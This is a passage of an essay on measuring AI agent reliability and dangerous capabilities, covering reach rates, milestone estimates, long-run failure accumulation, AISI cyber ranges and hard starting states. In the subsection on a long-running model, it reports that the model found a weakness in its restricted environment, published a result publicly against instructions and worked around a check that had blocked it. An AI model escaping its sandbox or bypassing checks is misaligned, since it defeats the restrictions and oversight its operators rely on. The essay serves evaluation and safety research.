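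| Gemini 3.7 Flash, placebo | 90 of 91 (98.9%) | 40 of 90 (44.4%) | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, help | 72 of 91 (79.1%) | 28 of 72 (38.9%) | 30.8% |

The help now made the agent less likely to see the value. The two conditions differed on 20 seeds, and the placebo did better on 19 of them, which is very unlikely to be chance. The fall in overall success is less certain (p = 0.08).

The newer model's main problem also came later in the task. It nearly always found the value without help but then failed in more than half of those runs. The experiment does not show why it failed or why the help backfired, and the group left two possible explanations untested. The message may have distracted a model that could already proceed without it, or limits chosen for the older model, including 1,024 tokens per response, may have hindered the newer one.

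The placebo itself may have had an effect. The reported totals imply that, after seeing the value, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded about a quarter of the time in baseline runs and 44% of the time in placebo runs. Shao and colleagues had planned to use baseline comparisons only descriptively, so this difference is suggestive at most. It is still a good reason to include runs with no message, because a placebo that changes behaviour is a poor substitute for normal operation.

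The reversal means a diagnosis applies to one model in one setup. After the first experiment, an engineer could reasonably have added the connection advice to the agent's standard instructions. That would have helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, but after an upgrade to Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same advice would have made the agent worse at finding the value.

A fixed starting state can cause a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator started every run just after the value appears, to skip the stage where the older model got stuck. If the rates in the placebo runs carried over, the older model would score 98% and the newer one 44%, a gap of 54 points, compared with 20 in full runs. An evaluator can reuse the checkpoints, seeds and messages for a new model, but has to remeasure the reach rate and the effect of help.

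### Tests that never reach their own question

Two other tasks in the study show how a final score can mislead. One was meant to compare how agents behave when an unclear result is temporary and when it persists. To reveal the difference, an agent had to retry after the first unclear result and get a second one, but this didn't happen in any of the 20 runs. The agents usually switched to another method straight away, and 18 of the 20 runs completed the task. We therefore can't use the high success rate to tell whether agents handle temporary and persistent unclear results differently.

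In the other task, the agent had to find a secret early on and use it later. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in four of five short runs and two of five long ones. In all five long runs, the agent found the secret, but in three it failed to find the place to use it, a step that only the long version required. In the other two, it found the place and used the secret correctly. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that the agent forgot the secret. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions differ in more than length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of memory.

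A short pilot would catch both problems. If few pilot runs reach the point where two versions of a task differ, the evaluator should redesign the task before paying for more runs.

### Milestones and expert help in tests for dangerous capabilities

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have long had to test agents that rarely get far enough. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested models on tasks including cybersecurity and acquiring resources without human help. When no full run succeeded, they wanted to know whether the agent's chance of success was one in a hundred or one in a million. They divided the task into milestones and started the agent at each one, from a state a person had prepared. For any milestone the agent still couldn't pass, they measured how much expert help it needed. As a last resort,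 they calculated the probability that the model would produce a human-written solution word for word.

Testing milestones separately makes much better use of a fixed number of runs. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so its overall success rate is 1 in 400. In 100 full runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. Testing each milestone 100 times takes about the same resources, and *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* calculates that it reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of 9.5.

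The method can also produce very small upper limits from very few runs. Phuong and colleagues ran the four-milestone test that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues later reanalysed, and calculated from each model's 40 failures that its chance of completing the task was below 1 in 2,700. Supporting the same limit with full runs would take about 10,000 consecutive failures. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from the transport assumption about prepared states and the assumption that the milestones are the only route to completing the task.

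Højmark and colleagues tested the second assumption on ten tasks, using 100 full runs of each task and 100 trials per milestone. When they required the agent to submit every intermediate answer in the right order, the milestone estimates were accurate for nine tasks. When they graded only the final answer, seven of the ten true success rates fell outside the estimates' 97.5% intervals. On a puzzle hunt through a series of folders, the estimate was 39%, but the agent got the final answer in 79% of runs. Agents sometimes skipped a step, guessed an intermediate answer or solved the problem in an unexpected way. Simply multiplying the milestone success rates leaves out these successes because they bypass the situation being tested.

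This bias is more serious in a test for danger, because it makes an agent look less capable than it is. It should be small for tasks whose steps have only one sensible order, such as the post's example of downloading a Bitcoin program, creating a wallet and generating an address. The bias is likely to be larger for open-ended work like building a website, where no list of milestones could include every good solution.

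The expert-help method works differently. At each step, the model proposes several next actions, and the evaluators sort them by how probable the model considers them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. If that is number i on the list, the help costs

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

The first action on the list adds 1 bit to the total, the second adds 2.6 and the fifth adds 4.9. Each bit halves the estimated chance of success, so a total of b bits gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵇ.

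The expert method is flawed because it counts at least 1 bit per step, even for a perfect agent. Each bit halves the estimated chance of success, so an agent whose first choice is right ten times in a row gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024. In the simplest of the ten tasks, the agent only had to keep doubling a number. It succeeded in 96% of runs, but the method put its chance at 0.4%. Adding easy steps to a task lowers the estimate even if they hardly affect the agent's success, so no formula can convert bits into success rates for all tasks.

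The post proposes a replacement in which the expert counts how many of ten proposed actions would make progress and then continues from the best one. This method estimated a 98% success rate on the doubling task. On a chemistry calculation it estimated 24%, but the agent completed that task in 58% of runs, even when every intermediate answer had to be right. The post concludes that, of these methods, only full runs are reliable enough for critical decisions. Evaluators therefore have no trustworthy way to measure very rare successes, although measuring how much help an agent needs is still useful for finding where it gets stuck.

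### Average progress and completion on a 32-step task

Partial progress can also mislead when an agent sometimes finishes the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The task has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps but finished the whole task in 3 of 10 attempts.

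Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 69% progress, which is more than twice its completion rate of 30%. The average also doesn't describe a typical run, because three runs completed all 32 steps and the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's failed runs therefore got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6's runs, and much of the difference between the two models' averages came from the three complete runs.

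Average progress is useful for tracking models that can't yet finish, because their completion rate is zero whether they stop at step 5 or step 25. But it is a poor measure of how likely a model is to reach a particular step. If the important situation is at step 28, the evaluator needs the share of runs that reached step 28. The average could be 22 whether a third of runs got that far or none did.

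A second AISI task, Cooling Tower, tests attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it, but got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching those systems, so AISI pointed out that the result didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Someone who had read the first failure as a lack of skill with industrial systems would have had little reason to expect this.

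The same page reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few runs, chance could explain that increase. Both tasks also start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so the completion rates measure how often a model succeeds once inside, not how often it could get in.

### Why the same start is cautious for danger and optimistic for reliability

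An agent can't reach the situation more than 100% of the time. So if it must pass through the situation to succeed, and the prepared start is at least as good as the states it would reach, its overall success rate is at most its success rate from that start. Whether this limit is useful depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out.

Suppose instead that the security team's agent, which starts with an administrator's login, copies the customer database in only 5% of runs. This overstates the danger, because an agent that also had to obtain the login would succeed in at most 5%. If the team can accept that risk, it doesn't need to know the reach rate. The database repair agent's 90% success rate from its favourable start is also an upper limit, but its owner needs to know that it will succeed often enough, which an upper limit can't show. In this case the favourable start overstated the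 agent's reliability, since its overall success rate was 18%.

The kind of error that matters depends on what the test is used for. A company worried about attackers can treat a completion rate on The Last Ones as a cautious estimate, at least for networks as weakly defended as the simulated one. A company that wants to hire out the same agent to test its clients' defences should treat that rate as optimistic.

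Another reason to start danger tests inside the situation is that a person could get the agent past the stage where it gets stuck, for example by giving it a stolen login. Even if the agent rarely reaches the situation on its own, that then offers little protection. How often it succeeds once there is a better guide to what it could do with that person's help.

The upper limit can still fail if the prepared state is worse for the agent than one it would have reached itself, for example because its own route would have taught it something useful. It can also fail if the agent finds a route that avoids the situation altogether. The limit covers only one run, so the risk grows with repeated attempts. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* recommends testing under conditions that conservatively approximate deployment and repeating the tests as those conditions change, since a starting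 state may no longer be favourable once users have given the agent better tools.

Starting states can also be favourable by accident. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router configuration error in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, let models reach protected internal systems from the beginning. The models still had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

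GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access the error gave it, so it would very probably have failed from the intended start. The other two models' 23 successes show what they can do from inside the network, but not whether they would have got there. AISI plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately in the next version, which should show both whether models can get in and what they can do once inside.

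AISI also stressed that the results show only the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). The start could still have been too easy. A bigger budget or better software might have produced faster or more capable attacks from the same position, but the results are a minimum only for what the models can do from inside the network.

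### What to report

Every result from a test of this kind should include three rates, with their counts. For the database repair agent, they would be:

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach rate | 20 of 100 | 20% | 13–29% |
| Success after reaching | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| Overall success | 18 of 100 | 18% | 11–27% |

The evaluator should also state where the runs started, what counted as reaching the situation, and what help and budget the agent had. They should give separate counts for successes that bypassed the situation and runs that broke for technical reasons. If some runs started inside the situation, the evaluator should report their success rate separately, because those runs may cover harder cases than the ones that got there unaided.

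When no run reaches the situation, the agent's success rate there is unknown, and the evaluator should leave it blank instead of entering 0%. Even if none of 20 runs reaches the situation, the true reach rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so a deployed agent might often face a situation in which it was never tested.

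## How failures in rare situations accumulate over long runs

A reach rate depends on the length of the run. An agent that meets a dangerous situation in 2% of 20-step runs could meet it in most 2,000-step runs. If the agent often handles that situation badly, the resulting failures can make up nearly all of its failures in deployment but barely lower its score in short tests.

### A model with two situations

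Suppose an agent's work consists of an ordinary situation, in which it never fails, and a rare one. At each step it enters the rare situation with probability 0.001. It then fails half the time and otherwise goes straight back to ordinary work. Its chance of failing at any one step is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, so its chance of failing at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ.

This comes to 1% over 20 steps, 22% over 500, 63% over 2,000 and 99% over 10,000.

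A hundred 20-step tests also contain 2,000 steps, so there is a 63% chance that at least one test fails and a 37% chance that they all pass. That 37% consists of a 14% chance that the agent never enters the rare situation and a 23% chance that it enters at least once and gets through every time. The pass rate is 100% in both cases, so the evaluator should also count how often the agent enters the rare situation.

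In this model, a hundred short tests, which an evaluator can run in parallel, are as likely to expose the problem as one long run with the same total number of steps. This is true only because the agent is equally likely to enter the rare situation at every step, including the first.

### Situations that only a long run can produce

Now suppose the rare situation can't arise until after step 500. By then, the agent's conversation might have outgrown the model's context window, so its software starts replacing old messages with summaries. A login might have expired, or the agent's temporary files might have filled the disk.

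If the agent can fail only after step 500, its chance of failing within 2,000 steps drops only from 63% to 53%, because 1,500 steps still carry the risk. But even a million 20-step tests from a fresh start would show no failures, because none of their 20 million steps would come after step 500. A hundred 600-step tests would include 10,000 steps after that point and would have a 99% chance of showing at least one failure.

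Short tests also miss failures that take time to develop. An agent might start working in the wrong directory, where any later command could overwrite something important. Suppose it enters such a situation with the same probability of 0.001, and then has a 1% chance of failing and a 1% chance of getting out at each later step. Half of these episodes still end in failure, but they last 50 steps on average, so a 20-step test will usually end before the agent either fails or gets out.

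The chance of entering the rare situation at each step can also rise during a run, because an agent might leave behind small mistakes, such as wrong notes or half-finished edits, that make serious trouble more likely later. Suppose this chance starts near zero and rises by one in a million with every step. Its average over 2,000 steps is still 0.001, but the cumulative risk grows roughly with the square of the number of steps while that risk remains small.

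| The rare situation | Failure within 20 steps | Failure within 2,000 steps | Chance that a hundred 20-step tests show no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at every step | 1.0% | 63% | 37% |
| Possible only after step 500 | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Agent stays in it for 50 steps on average | 0.17% | 61% | 85% |
| More likely with every step | 0.01% | 63% | 99% |

These agents have similar reliability over 2,000 steps, but their short-test failure rates range from 1% to zero. Extrapolating at a constant failure rate gives the correct long-run figure only for the first agent. For the agent that gets stuck, even a perfectly measured short-test failure rate of 0.17% leads to a forecast of a 15% chance of failure over 2,000 steps, a quarter of the true figure.

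### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a US Army Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, traces the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the system stayed on.

The battery's computer counted tenths of a second from its last start. To predict where an incoming missile would appear next, it converted this count into a number with a fractional part, which its 24-bit registers couldn't hold exactly. The resulting error grew in proportion to the running time, and it shifted the area that the radar searched by about 7 metres after one hour and 137 metres after 20. After about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside that area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more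 than 100 hours, and at 100 hours the shift was about 687 metres.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours at one site. After two hours, the search area would have shifted by about 14 metres, so no number of two-hour trials would have produced a miss from this cause. The Patriot resembles the agent whose rare situation can't arise before step 500, except that chance played almost no part in its failure, since the battery would track a Scud in its first hours and lose it after 20.

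Measuring the shift, and not only hits and misses, revealed the problem in time. Two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, and the system would lose its target at 50%, so it could run for about 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours before failing. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work out this limit. They assumed that other users weren't running the system for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February they warned users about very long run times but did not say how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

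Engineers call this kind of gradual decline software aging. Other common causes are memory that a program never releases and files that it never closes. An evaluator can look for similar trends in an agent by recording the length of its conversation, the free disk space or the number of broken tests throughout a run. If one of these moves steadily towards a known limit, a run of moderate length may be enough to estimate when the agent will reach it. The estimate depends on recording the right quantity and knowing how it grows, and both are harder for an agent than for a clock.

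### A simulated lender over 132 months

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, in which an agent manages the finances of a simulated lending company for up to 132 months. The company starts in a favourable state, with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Each month the agent can look up information, then either closes the books to get accurate accounts, requests capital or does nothing. Requests can fail, and capital takes one to six months to arrive. The run ends if cash falls below zero.

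The group tested eleven models and reports that 16% of runs lasted all 132 months, though the survival rates it lists for individual models average 19%. Two finance professionals who played the same simulation both kept the company running. Most of the agents' failures came between months 40 and 60, after economic conditions worsened.

The most detailed survival figures come from Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*. They describe crises at months 32, 59 and 112, which the simulator doesn't disclose to the agent. Loan repayment falls from 98% to 90% in the first crisis, to 60% in the second and to 40% in the third, when new capital also becomes very hard to raise. They ran four models 50 times each without guidance, and another 50 times with a system that advises the agent at each step on what to do next. These are the percentages of runs that reached each crisis and the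 end:

| Model | Month 32 | Month 59 | Month 112 | Month 132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 78 | 52 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, guided | 100 | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 38 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, guided | 100 | 54 | 46 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, guided | 100 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 42 | 28 | 26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, guided | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

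A test that ended at month 32 would have shown no failures, because all 800 runs in the study reached that month, including those that used two other methods to give the agents a memory of past runs. Such a test could not have distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished 44% of its unguided runs, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which finished none.

Stopping at month 58 would have been far more informative, because many companies failed between the first two crises. But it would still have missed an important difference between Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without guidance, Grok reached month 59 in 21 of 50 runs and Gemini in 19, which is no real difference in a sample of that size. Yet Grok finished 13 runs and Gemini only 3. Extrapolating from survival to month 59 at a constant failure rate would have predicted that Claude would finish 57% of its runs, Grok 14% and Gemini 11%. The actual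 figures were 44%, 26% and 6%, so the forecast was too high for Claude and Gemini and too low for Grok.

Because raising capital takes time, a run can pass a test when it has almost failed. In one unguided run, Grok had $14.2 million at month 31 and identified no risk of bankruptcy. It requested capital at month 32, when it had $6.2 million, and was down to $683,000 a month later. A test that stopped at month 32 would have recorded the company as surviving. In the guided run with the same random seed, Grok requested capital at month 27, received $28.8 million at month 30 and survived to the end. This is only one pair of runs, but Lu and colleagues also found that early fundraising was associated with longer survival for all four models.

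Checking the company's cash partway through a run could have missed the danger. In one run that Han and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 examined the company's finances carefully in the first month and recognised that new loans could drain its cash. It then mostly did nothing. Cash rose to $40.3 million by month 24, more than two and a half times the starting amount, so the company would have looked healthy in a two-year test. By month 27 cash had fallen to $34.4 million, but the agent cited an older figure and did not investigate the fall. GPT-5.4 did not finish this run or any of its others. A better warning sign would have been how rarely it checked the accounts, since it used no information tools in 15 of the 26 months after the first.

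The survival rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable. In Han and colleagues' setup, the company collects between 85% and 100% of its receivables, which doesn't seem to allow the severe crises that Lu and colleagues describe. The two groups may therefore have used different versions of the simulator.

### Many copies failing for the same cause

If a company runs a thousand copies of an agent and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of ten will fail each day. If the failures are independent, more than twenty will rarely fail on the same day. But the failures could all be caused by changes to a website that every copy uses. If the website changes on 2% of days and half the copies fail each time, the average is still ten failures a day, but about 500 copies fail on the days when the website changes and none fail on other days.

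A week-long trial with all thousand copies has an 87% chance of missing such a day. It would then contain 7,000 daily results without a failure. If the copies failed independently, this would be strong evidence that the daily failure rate is well below 1%. But they all depend on the same website, so the trial contains only seven days' worth of evidence about this cause. Running the trial for longer would provide more evidence, but adding copies would not.

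Copies of one model can also share a habit that is harmless until conditions change. In all 50 unguided runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised no capital and failed before the second crisis. If a company had used that model to manage 50 similar lenders in the same economy, they might all have failed at about the same time, however well each had done in its first two years.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the choice of model can affect a whole group. The study ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Agents could die by running out of energy or through a vote. All ten survived in the towns that used only Claude Sonnet 4.6 or only Gemini 3 Flash, while none survived in those that used only Grok 4.1 Fast or only GPT-5-mini. Three survived in the fifth town, which used all four models.

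The agents in each town affected one another, so the deaths could reflect those interactions as well as weaknesses the copies shared. The group works for the company that built the platform. It shows one run per town but reports that repeated runs had similar outcomes. It found that the towns clearly differed within the first week. For these failures, a test half as long as the full run would have given useful warning.

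Nobody died in the Gemini town, but its total number of thefts, assaults and arson attacks rose at an almost constant rate for all 15 days, so survival alone would have given a misleading picture. In the mixed town, the total rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain one another, but the deaths of seven agents could also have reduced the number of crimes.

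### A long-running model that kept trying

A more persistent agent can run into trouble more often even if each attempt is no riskier. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting around a restriction on each attempt. If it makes a hundred attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that ends after the first few attempts would probably show the restriction holding.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in a model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. Staff saw them during limited internal use, but the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured them. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it was told to share a result only inside the company, but after about an hour it found a weakness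 in its restricted environment and published the result on a public website. In another, it worked around a check that had blocked one of its actions.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It argues that evaluations should match deployment runs in kind and length. It also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training the model to retain them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. A short test would be poor at detecting this weakness because the agent would have received its instructions recently.

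The account shows that these failures happened and that the existing tests had missed them. It doesn't give the number of runs or the failure rate per hour, so nobody can use it to calculate how quickly the risk grew. It also doesn't show that the tests missed the behaviour only because of their length. The model was new and unusually persistent, and the tests may also have lacked the restrictions it tried to get around.

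### When recovery stops the accumulation

An agent that reliably repairs its recoverable failures still faces a growing chance of an irreversible one as it keeps running. A recoverable mistake can also become irreversible over time. For example, a lender that is short of capital can recover if its agent notices and asks for help six months before the money runs out, but the same request can come too late with one month left. After the long-running model published its result, OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen the method and used it. Evaluators should therefore record whether an agent notices a mistake and how long it takes.

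In the two-situation model, an agent that repairs 90% of its failures has a 10% chance of an irreversible failure within 2,000 steps, compared with 63% without repairs. The chance still reaches 63% after 20,000 steps. Unless the agent can repair every kind of failure in time, recovery slows the accumulation of risk but doesn't stop it.

Advice that prevents failures has similar limits. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues let a system revise its advice over ten rounds of practice on EnterpriseArena. Before the practice, it survived none of 20 new test runs; afterwards, it survived 17 of 20. The system learned to check cash and forecast how long it would last before seeking capital, which should be useful in any downturn. But the practice runs had to last long enough for the agent to run out of money, and the simulator schedules its crises in the same months every run. The experiment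 doesn't show how well the advice would work if the crises came earlier or had a different cause.

### What monitoring and restarts can prevent

A monitor can stop failures from accumulating if it detects the problem and acts before any irreversible step. One that checks each action separately may miss a series of actions that are harmless individually but harmful together. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it until a user has looked. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. These were known incidents, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. If a thousand copies of an agent share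 one monitor, a kind of failure it cannot detect can go unstopped in all of them.

Restarts work when the cause of failure builds up in something that the restart clears. Restarting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero, so doing it every few hours would have kept the search area close to the target. In the earlier examples, suppose the operator restarts the agent every 200 steps and the restart returns everything to its original state. The chance of failure over 2,000 steps then changes as follows:

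- If the rare situation is equally likely at every step, it stays at 63%, because a fresh agent is just as likely to meet it.
- If the situation can arise only after 500 steps without a restart, it falls from 53% to zero.
- If the agent tends to get stuck, it falls from 61% to 52%. Restarting every 20 steps would lower it to 15%.
- If the entry rate rises with accumulated mistakes, it falls from 63% to 10%.

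Restarting an agent often clears only its conversation. EnterpriseArena clears the conversation every month and leaves the agent a notepad, but the company's cash and debts carry over, and most companies still fail. The coding agents in ChainSWE likewise did much worse in repositories containing their own earlier edits, even when they began a new conversation for each bug. To remove that kind of damage, an operator also has to restore the files. That may erase useful work, and no restore can undo payments or sent messages.

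Complete restarts also make short tests more useful, because they divide a long deployment into short runs. If the operator restarts everything every 200 steps, a 200-step test covers the whole period in which problems can build up. For the agent whose entry rate rises, such a test has a 1% chance of failure, which gives the correct 10% chance over ten periods. A 20-step test would still be too short, because it covers only the beginning of each period, when the risk is lowest.

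## Choosing difficult starting states

An agent may need thousands of steps to reach a server with a full backup disk, or a repository containing several of its own failed fixes. Evaluators can study uncommon failures in fewer steps by using hard starts, which are starting states chosen because they are difficult, damaged or rarely reached. Hard starts can also mislead, in ways that depend on where the state came from. Evaluators take them from the agent's own runs, other agents' failures, records of real use, deliberate damage to a clean state, or a search for states that make the agent fail. States from the agent's own runs are usually the closest to real use, and states from a search are usually the furthest from it.

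### States saved from the agent's own runs

The most direct method is to continue the agent's own runs from a saved point, so that each starting state contains the kinds of mistakes that agent makes. In ChainSWE, for example, the agent continues from repositories it produced itself.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and sometimes a command line. They joined existing desktop tasks into longer workflows in which a later task needs the result of an earlier one. In 619 failed runs by six agents, they located the first mistake that the agent never undid. They saved states at that step and 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps later, which gave 2,250 starting states. Each agent resumed from states in its own failed runs, with the recorded history but no warning that anything was wrong.

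The agents usually failed to recover. GPT-5.5 did best, but it never completed more than 25.5% of tasks at any depth, even counting a task as complete if one of three runs succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 never exceeded 7.7%, although it noticed the inherited mistake more often than the other five agents (44.0% of the time at one depth).

From a clean start, GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the original desktop tasks under the same three-run rule. Much of the difference may come from harder tasks rather than from the mistakes. The workflows typically combine three of the original tasks, and all the hard starts come from workflows that the agent had failed once. Suppose an agent always completes half of its workflows and completes the other half in 30% of attempts. Its clean success rate is 65%, but every failed run comes from the second half, where a clean restart would also succeed only 30% of the time.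 An evaluator who saves states from failed runs should therefore also rerun the same tasks from the beginning.

The comparison between depths has a similar weakness. GPT-5.5's score rose from 20.1% at the mistake itself to 25.5% after 20 steps, then fell to 18.9% after 25. Hu and colleagues suggest that the score fell because agents see only the last 20 screenshots, so the original mistake had just dropped out of view. That is plausible, but the first depth has 602 states and the last has only 231, so the depths cover different failures. Comparing only the failures that have a state at every depth would be a fairer test.

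Experts also repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes in the states the agents left, so that each history contains a single root cause. This makes a failure easier to explain, but an agent at work may have to deal with several mistakes at once.

Replaying a saved run can also show how much a mistake reduced the agent's chance of success. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) used 83 failed runs by EvoCUA-32B, an open-weight computer-use model. They replayed the recorded actions up to a chosen step and let the agent continue from there five times. They compared starting from the beginning, just before the first error, at a random earlier step, and at a step picked by another model. All three later starting points produced more successes than the beginning. The advantage was largest when they counted only the first one or two continuations, and narrowed as extra attempts gave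 the full restarts more chances to succeed.

A start just before the error is favourable because it keeps the agent's good work and leaves out the error. It is still useful as a control for a hard start just after the error. The task, history and remaining work are nearly the same at both starts, so if the agent succeeds in 60% of continuations from just before the error and 20% from just after it, the error probably accounts for most of the 40-point difference.

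States from an agent's own runs go out of date when the agent changes. A new model will make different mistakes, and a new memory system will leave different notes. Producing these states also takes a full run, which is slow if the situation appears only after several hours.

### States left by other agents

Evaluators often compare agents by starting them all from the same problems left by an earlier run. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, did this in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). It ran the small model GPT-4o-mini on Terminal-Bench, kept the failed runs, and had stronger models continue from them with the same environment and record of actions. The stronger models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% on the recovery tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first on the original tasks to third on the recovery tasks, while GPT-5, which had scored 20.2% from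 clean starts, came first.

Keeping only failed runs removes the tasks that even a weak model can solve, so the fall from 26.3% to 11.2% overstates the damage done by the state those runs left behind. If GPT-4o-mini had solved 17% of the tasks and the stronger models always solved those too, the stronger models would average 11.2% on the remaining tasks even from a clean start. In that extreme case, selection would explain the whole fall. Its true effect is probably smaller.

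Another of Letta's comparisons avoids this problem because it changes only what the new agent receives. Agents did best when they received only the altered environment, worse when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when they received the full record. Both the files and the history can therefore make a starting state difficult, and an evaluator who supplies only the files may make the test easier than the conditions the agent will face in deployment.

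Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected errors from 4,568 runs by ten open-weight models in customer service, tool use and personal apps. They saved 129 states immediately after an error and had 12 models continue from them. One error, for example, is turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Each model started with four levels of help:

- no help;
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake;
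- the location of the mistake;
- a plan for repairing it.

The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a plan. On average, the models corrected the error in 2% of runs at each of the first three levels and in 11% with a plan. Pointing to the exact action hardly helped, so most of these models' difficulty wasn't just in noticing that something had gone wrong.

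To count as a recovery, a run had to repair the earlier error and finish the task. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the user. Scoring only task completion would have greatly overstated recovery. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original task test left the earlier error in place, including duplicate payments in some runs. Tests that start from a damaged state therefore need a separate check that the damage was repaired.

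Shared states make comparisons between agents fair, but they don't show how an agent copes with its own errors. GPT-6.1-sol's 16% success rate is for repairing mistakes made by ten other models, and it might rarely make those mistakes itself. An inherited record can also be unusable. In 49 of Dokme and colleagues' runs, the software serving the model rejected the restored history or the model returned nothing, and they counted these runs as failed recoveries. These were under 1% of the runs, but an evaluator with a less careful setup could mistake a formatting problem for poor recovery.

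### States from deployment records

Records of real use can supply starting states that nobody would think to invent. An engineer uses a deployed agent's log to rebuild the files, accounts and conversation as they stood at some moment, then starts a test from there. OpenAI did something similar when it built new evaluations from incidents involving its long-running model.

A starting state can be hard to rebuild from a log, which usually records the agent's messages and actions but not everything those actions touched. Another program may have changed a file between two actions, or an outside service may have given an answer that it wouldn't give today. Removing customers' personal data also changes the state. If the agent's next step depended on a name in a spreadsheet, replacing every name with "Customer 1" may remove what made the state difficult.

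Selective reporting also skews the sample. Suppose silent mistakes and crashes are equally common, but users report 80% of the crashes and only 5% of the silent mistakes. Crashes then make up 94% of the reports. An evaluator who draws all the hard starts from those reports will mostly test whether the agent can recover from obvious errors.

Sampling moments at random from all jobs, including the ones nobody complained about, avoids this. It is an inefficient way to find hard states, because most of the moments will be ordinary, but it shows how common each kind of state is. Incident reports are better for finding dangerous states. An evaluator with access to deployment records should use both and label each starting state by its source.

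### Controlled perturbations of clean states

An evaluator can cause damage deliberately rather than wait for it to occur. The evaluator then knows exactly what is wrong, can repeat the same damage for every agent, and can run the task without it as a control. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) made functions unavailable partway through a task while ensuring that another combination of functions could still solve it. The agents struggled to form and carry out backup plans.

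Perturbation is especially useful for comparing remedies. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected tool errors into an isolated copy of GitLab, a service for managing code, and checked the resulting files and issues. In three comparisons, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0.00 and +1.06 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder. Revised advice did better in a later study of six related tasks, producing the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, against 142 with neutral feedback. Without a matched control, it would have been easy to credit the original advice with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

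Injected faults tend to be too obvious. A function that stops working returns an error message, but an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong line gets a message that the action succeeded. In Hu and colleagues' runs, 78% of natural errors became evident only three or more steps later, and the median delay was 17 steps.

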